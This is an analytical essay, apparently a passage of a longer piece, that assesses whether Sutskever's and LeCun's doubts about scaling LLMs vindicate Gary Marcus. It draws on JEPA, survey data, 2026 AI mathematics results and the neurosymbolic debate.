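LeCun stayed at Meta for five years after publicly comparing scaled-up language models to airplanes, so his opinion of LLMs can't by itself explain why he left in 2025. Meta's management had changed. Mark Zuckerberg reacted to Llama 4 by pushing harder on LLMs and quick products, and people with other priorities had less freedom to pursue them. Marcus also attributes the departure to management, writing that by sidelining LeCun, Zuckerberg and Wang had "made it impossible for LeCun to stay."

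The two causes of LeCun's departure can't be fully separated, because the dispute over management was partly about what to build. Still, his departure adds almost nothing to the evidence about scaling. It confirms that he meant what he said and was willing to risk the last years of his career on it. Whether he is right depends on what LLMs and his alternative can do.

AMI Labs, which is pursuing LeCun's alternative to LLMs, had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026, when he gave a public lecture at Brown University. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS." He was more careful about his own approach, saying that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human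 intelligence, without having reached it. That timetable gives no reason to expect AMI Labs to have settled the argument by the end of 2026, and its funding is evidence only of investors' hopes.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), starts from a difference between text and video. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun spent years on models that predict missing or future details of their input. He told ZDNET that he gave up on them around 2020, after attempts to apply the idea to images had been "a complete failure." This acknowledged change of mind was about how to learn from images and video.

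His usual example is a self-driving car. The car's camera sees a child running after a ball. It also sees leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. The car needs to predict where the child will go and can ignore the rest. Training a JEPA on such video goes roughly like this:

1. Take two stretches of the same video, x (the last few seconds) and y (the next second).
2. One neural network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, s_x. Another encoder turns y into a list, s_y. These lists are the abstract representations.
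3. A third network, the predictor, takes s_x and guesses s_y.
4. An algorithm adjusts the networks to make the distance between the guess and s_y smaller.

The system never has to draw the next frame. If the encoders record the position of every leaf, the predictor will get the leaves wrong and the error will go up, so leaving them out lowers the error. The child's path is easier to predict, so the encoders can keep it without adding much error.

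If the encoders always output the same numbers, whatever the video, the prediction would be perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, training also has to push the encoders to keep as much information about the video as they can. In VICReg, one technique from LeCun's group, each number in the list has to vary from one input to another, and the numbers must not be correlated with each other. LeCun concedes that this is a rough measure of information. For example, two quantities that trace out a spiral can be uncorrelated even though a single number, the position along the spiral, determines both.

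For planning, the predictor also needs to take in an action, such as braking. LeCun defines a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. The car could then try out several sequences of actions in its representation, score each predicted outcome with a cost function, and pick the sequence with the lowest score. Engineers in the early space age computed rocket trajectories in much this way, and LeCun doesn't claim the method is new.

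### Two ideas of a world model

Marcus uses "world model" differently, to mean a store of the "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" that he thinks formal reasoning requires. In the driving example, his kind of system might hold a statement that a child is behind the parked van and a rule that children chase balls into the road. A program could look up both and draw the conclusion, and an engineer could read them. In a JEPA, the same facts would be spread across the numbers in s_x, if they were there at all. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* accordingly treats world models and neurosymbolic AI as separate bets.

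This dispute rests on an older disagreement about what a learner has to start with. In a Financial Times interview from January 2026, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, LeCun recalled reading a debate between Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget as a student and deciding that Chomsky had to be wrong, because "we learn everything." He doesn't quite hold to that in practice. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that LeCun's most famous work, the convolutional network, has a built-in assumption about images, and that his position paper includes a "hard-wired" module for computing discomfort. Marcus asked why LeCun drew the line at symbols. LeCun's answer rests mostly on the history of image and speech recognition, where engineers spent years hand-crafting the early stages of their systems before networks that learned everything from data made that work obsolete. He expects the same to happen with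 common sense.

The gap between LeCun and Marcus narrowed a little in 2022, when LeCun and Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed human-like AI would need to manipulate symbols. Marcus could fairly call this a walk-back, because LeCun had co-written a 2015 review calling for new methods to replace rule-based symbol manipulation. LeCun still wanted the system to learn the skill, and Marcus replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." By that definition, an ordinary neural network that learned to do algebra reliably might count as a success for neurosymbolic AI, and the remedy claim would then give little guidance about what to build.

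In January 2026, Marcus gave a technical reason and a managerial one for expecting AMI Labs to fall short. On the technical side, he endorsed a LinkedIn post by Denis O., who argued that JEPA contains no geometry, physics or causal map, and cannot recover once its input drifts too far from its training data. Part of this argument assumes its conclusion. Nobody writes geometry into a JEPA, but LeCun is betting that the network will learn what it needs, and a version that takes actions as input is at least an attempt to learn causes. The point about unfamiliar input is stronger, because Marcus has found the same weakness in neural networks since the 1990s, and a new training objective doesn't obviously fix it. Marcus made a still stronger point when he observed that a fairly large team at Meta had worked on JEPA for several years and produced "just a handful of papers that don't seem earth-shaking."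 LeCun said in 2022 that joint embedding worked well for recognising images, but warned that using it to train a world model might run into obstacles his team couldn't overcome.

Marcus's managerial reason is that LeCun's habit of not crediting others will ruin morale. This may be true, but Marcus is a party to the dispute over credit and offers no evidence from anyone who works at the company.

LeCun made his fullest recent case against LLMs in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He argues that science is mostly finding the right representation. For example, the planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but putting the Sun at the centre makes their motion easy to predict. Similarly, the gas law PV = nRT predicts pressure without tracking the position of every molecule. He says an LLM has no such model of the world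 to plan with. It produces one token after another, and systems that generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive kind of search. Companies can pay experts to write example answers for further training, but there will always be questions that no expert covered.

LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. The Next Web reports his estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs had trained on, nearly all of it non-verbal. This supports his case less than it seems to, because most of what a child sees is detail, such as leaves and ripples, that a good learner would discard by the logic of JEPA. People who write have already discarded much of that detail. How much usable knowledge is left in each case is an open question that can't be settled by the 50-to-1 ratio.

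## Whether their agreement shows that Marcus was right

Marcus has never set out his argument from Sutskever and LeCun step by step, but it seems to need three premises:

- Two leading researchers now hold the view that Marcus has held for years.
- They moved to it because of evidence.
- If experts move to a view because of evidence, their agreement confirms the forecast of whoever held it before them.

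Sutskever and LeCun agree with Marcus that scaling alone is insufficient, but neither has endorsed his remedy. Marcus could reply that the shared claim was the main point. In a May 9 post on X, Marcus (2026) again described his "wall" essay as an argument about AGI, though he said it was also an argument for symbolic tools.

LeCun isn't a convert, because he was already comparing scaled-up language models to airplanes bound for the moon in 2020. Sutskever did become more doubtful between 2023 and 2025, and that is better evidence than LeCun's continued scepticism, because something presumably changed his mind. But the main reasons he gave Patel, the limited supply of text and the models' poor generalization, were ones anybody could check, and he offered no measurements. Readers can judge whether he was right by looking at what models do now, without relying on his word from November 2025.

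The weakest step in the argument is inferring from Sutskever and LeCun's agreement that Marcus was right. Even if every AI researcher believed that LLMs would never reach human level, his forecast could still be wrong. Agreement can make the forecast more probable, but how much more depends on what the two men know, what they stand to gain, and how surprising it is that they agree.

### Expertise and money

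Few people know more about neural networks than Sutskever and LeCun, but neither had recent inside knowledge of the most successful language models. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, eighteen months before the interview. LeCun was at Meta until late 2025, and Meta's latest model had disappointed.

Both men now lead companies whose success depends on there being something better than a larger LLM. According to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sutskever's SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, then $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. Dina reported that neither company disclosed the amount, but Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. Globes reports a similar figure for Nvidia's investment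 but puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, $1 billion less than the three investments add up to. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion.

SSI had no product and no revenue when Nvidia invested, so its valuation rests on the belief that Sutskever has ideas the big labs lack. If OpenAI or Google could get the same results by building a bigger model, they could outspend SSI. Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's research, but the investment may not be an endorsement of that research. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and according to Globes, Nvidia will probably recover its investment by selling SSI processors.

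These interests can't explain where the opinions came from. LeCun held his view five years before he had a company to promote. Sutskever voiced his early doubts while working for OpenAI, which had as much to gain from scaling as anyone. The interests might explain some of the two men's confidence, and the same is true of the heads of the big labs, who need investors to believe the opposite, and of Marcus. He ends his December 2025 post by telling readers that he warned them about scaling years before anyone else did, and asking them to subscribe.

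### What most researchers already thought

Marcus cites a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. AAAI asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs.

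Most researchers in the sample had doubts eight months before Sutskever's interview, so two more doubters shouldn't change anyone's mind by much. Suppose 80% of experts would doubt scaling if it were insufficient, and 60% would doubt it even if it were going to work, since researchers tend to think research is necessary. One expert's doubts then multiply the odds that scaling is insufficient by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Two experts who made up their minds independently multiply the odds by about 1.78, which raises an even chance to 64%. If both were reacting to the same disappointing models, the probability is closer to 57%, the result for one expert. The 80% and 60% are invented, but the effect stays modest as long as doubt is common whether or not scaling is sufficient.

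Marcus also chose whom to cite, and in a field where three-quarters of researchers are doubtful, anybody can find two famous doubters. The best reply is that doubters are presumably rarer among the few people who, like Sutskever, built the GPT models than in universities, so his agreement should count for more than the calculation allows. That seems right, but the case then depends on him alone.

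The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60% of respondents to the same survey expected that at least half of the methods would have to be symbolic to reach human-like thinking. AAAI has a long tradition of symbolic research, so its members may lean that way. Still, this result supports Marcus's claim about the remedy better than anything Sutskever or LeCun has said. All these opinions predate the results of 2026, which are more direct evidence.

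### Returns on pre-training

Google released Gemini 3 a week before Patel published his interview with Sutskever. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini project at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that his team had improved both pre-training and the later stages of training. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any they had seen and there were "no walls in sight."

This counts against the view that pre-training could no longer produce gains. But Vinyals was promoting a product, and he published no figures for computing power, so readers can't tell whether returns had diminished. If Google had used five times as much compute to get one jump and twenty times as much to get the next jump of the same size, both Vinyals and the diminishing-returns claim would be right. "Improving" pre-training can also mean finding better data or a better algorithm.

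To produce evidence against the diminishing-returns claim, a company would have to multiply pre-training compute by the same factor twice, change nothing else, and find that the second increase helped with useful work at least as much as the first. Companies have little reason to publish that experiment for their best models, so outsiders also can't tell how much of the gains of 2026 came from larger pre-training, RL, test-time compute or tools. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that one family of Anthropic's Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. If the report is right, progress is very expensive, as one would expect if returns are diminishing, but a single total doesn't show how much improvement each dollar bought.

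### A year of progress in mathematics

The stall claim has held up much worse. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the top tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

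AI then helped solve perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had worked on it for more than 150 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

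In his reply, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but wrote that AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge did choose the approach and set up the key analogy, but he also wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An older argument relied on an ingredient that is hard to find among the whole numbers, and he credits Claude with a surprising suggestion for replacing it. Other results needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

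Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. Alpöge's announcement describes one of the ideas behind it as "new and shocking," though mathematicians will need a long time to judge. The written version is about 60,000 pages long. Marcus repeated Alpöge's original figure of 250,000, which Alpöge admitted a day later was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding. Their objection is fair as a point about the purpose of mathematics, but it gives no reason to think AI's abilities have stalled.

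New models improved substantially on hard tests, whereas a year or two of little improvement would have supported the claim that progress had stalled. Programming advanced as well as mathematics, and in April Marcus himself called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM."

### Why this doesn't settle the insufficiency claim

LeCun's airplane comparison implies that a model could prove every theorem anyone gives it and still be unable to learn an ordinary job the way a new employee does.

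Marcus thinks mathematics is a special case because a model that writes Lean code can immediately check whether a step is valid. It can also draw on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that people built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and the results of 2026 fit that prediction well. He compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he describes as brute force used "in a special-purpose way."

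The comparison with Deep Blue is poor because Deep Blue only played chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. The point about checking is better, though Marcus may concede more by making it than he would like. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test," including AI research itself. If that is right, a model built by current methods might find the missing ideas that Marcus, Sutskever and LeCun all think are necessary. The claim that scaling is insufficient would then be technically true, but a company that had bet everything on scaling would still have got what it wanted.

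The claim would be refuted by a system that did the full range of human cognitive work and was built by enlarging current methods without any new idea. People would need to agree in advance on what counts as a new idea, and they haven't. Marcus's own version, about scaling *pure* LLMs, may never get a proper test, because the leading companies have added so much else. This is mild evidence that they considered pure scaling a poor investment, but they could have decided that on price alone.

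Progress on reasoning is still some evidence against the insufficiency claim. In 2022, Marcus expected trouble with reasoning to persist as models grew, and each hard reasoning problem that AI solves removes one candidate for what is missing. Someone who believed the claim mainly because LLMs couldn't do mathematics should believe it less now, but someone who believed it because models learn slowly from experience has less reason to change their mind.

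### Whether the new systems are neurosymbolic

Marcus has mainly responded to the year's progress by claiming it as support for his own view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he examined leaked source code from Claude Code and described a 3,167-line component as largely a big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He concluded, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the LLM, and called Claude Code's success complete vindication. He now makes a similar argument about Lean.

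Marcus is at least being consistent. His 2018 paper described deep learning as one tool among many, not as something researchers should abandon, and a system that passes work back and forth between a neural network and a program fits that description. He is also right that some enthusiasts once expected the network to do everything.

Critics answer that Marcus has replaced a bold claim with a modest one. They say he spent years telling people that LLMs were the wrong approach and now counts an LLM with a code interpreter as a victory. The broad definition also makes it hard to distinguish his forecast from what everybody was doing anyway. A reader commented under Marcus's post that GPT-3 already had hand-written filters around it that looked for forbidden strings. If such code makes a system neurosymbolic, the models Marcus criticized in 2022 were neurosymbolic too.

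It also matters whether the results come from the model or the software around it. In the Riemann proof, Lean checked the steps, but Claude and Alpöge had to think of them. Human mathematicians use Lean as well, and nobody concludes that their intelligence is in the software. To test this with Claude Code, one could run the same program with an older model, then run the new model with a bare-bones program, and compare. Marcus reports no such comparison, so he hasn't shown that scaling wasn't the cause. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wrote in its *Nine AI predictions for 2026* that Claude Code with a new model, Opus 4.5, changed his mind about AI's impact. Claude Code had been available for months by then, which hints that the improvement came from the model.

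Smaller experiments provide better evidence for the remedy claim. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. It scored 13.33% on the public problems and cost $0.000035 per task. They then combined it with the previous year's best neural entry, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They present this as showing that the combination beats either part alone. Because the contest limits hardware, the results are better evidence about efficiency than about what the largest models can do. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes another hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. But he admits that its designers built it for one purpose, and that the neurosymbolic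 approach is "not a panacea."

Marcus wants explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models next, and that version of his claim about the remedy is easier to test. If an ordinary network did the full range of human cognitive work, using only the kinds of tools that people also use, that would be evidence against him. Evidence in his favour would be systems with built-in structured knowledge outperforming such networks on general tasks at a similar cost.

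### His forecasts for 2026

Around the turn of the year, Marcus scored himself at sixteen out of seventeen on his "high confidence" predictions for 2025 and made several more for 2026. He expected work on world models and neurosymbolic AI to grow, and AMI Labs's funding supports at least the prediction about world models. He also expected household robots to be mostly demonstrations and AI to become an issue in the midterm elections, but neither prediction has much to do with scaling.

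He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble. He allowed that valuations might rise before falling, which makes the forecast hard to test, but the timing looks wrong. In his post on Sutskever, he quoted a valuation of about $183 billion for Anthropic. A year later, after a sharp fall in AI shares, he wrote that the company would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion when it went public, eight times as much. He admitted that the high valuations had lasted far longer than he expected. Shares did fall, and he had warned of this since 2023. But a share price reflects competition and costs as well as what the technology can do, so Hashim's colleague Jasper Jackson did not contradict himself when he forecast, in the same Transformer article, that the bubble would deflate and also that reports of scaling's death were exaggerated.

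Marcus's forecast closest to the argument is that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. It has held so far, with a year still to run, but it is weak evidence for his view over his opponents' because many people who believe in scaling also expect AGI later than that. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* lists Marcus and Sutskever together as saying that AGI isn't coming soon, then points out that a decade now counts as a long time to wait. Sutskever's own range for when AGI will arrive starts at five years.

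A better test would be a list of things that LLMs won't be able to do by a given date. Marcus made something like this when he chose the tasks for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. At the end of 2025 he judged that no system had solved more than four of them, and that perhaps none had solved any.
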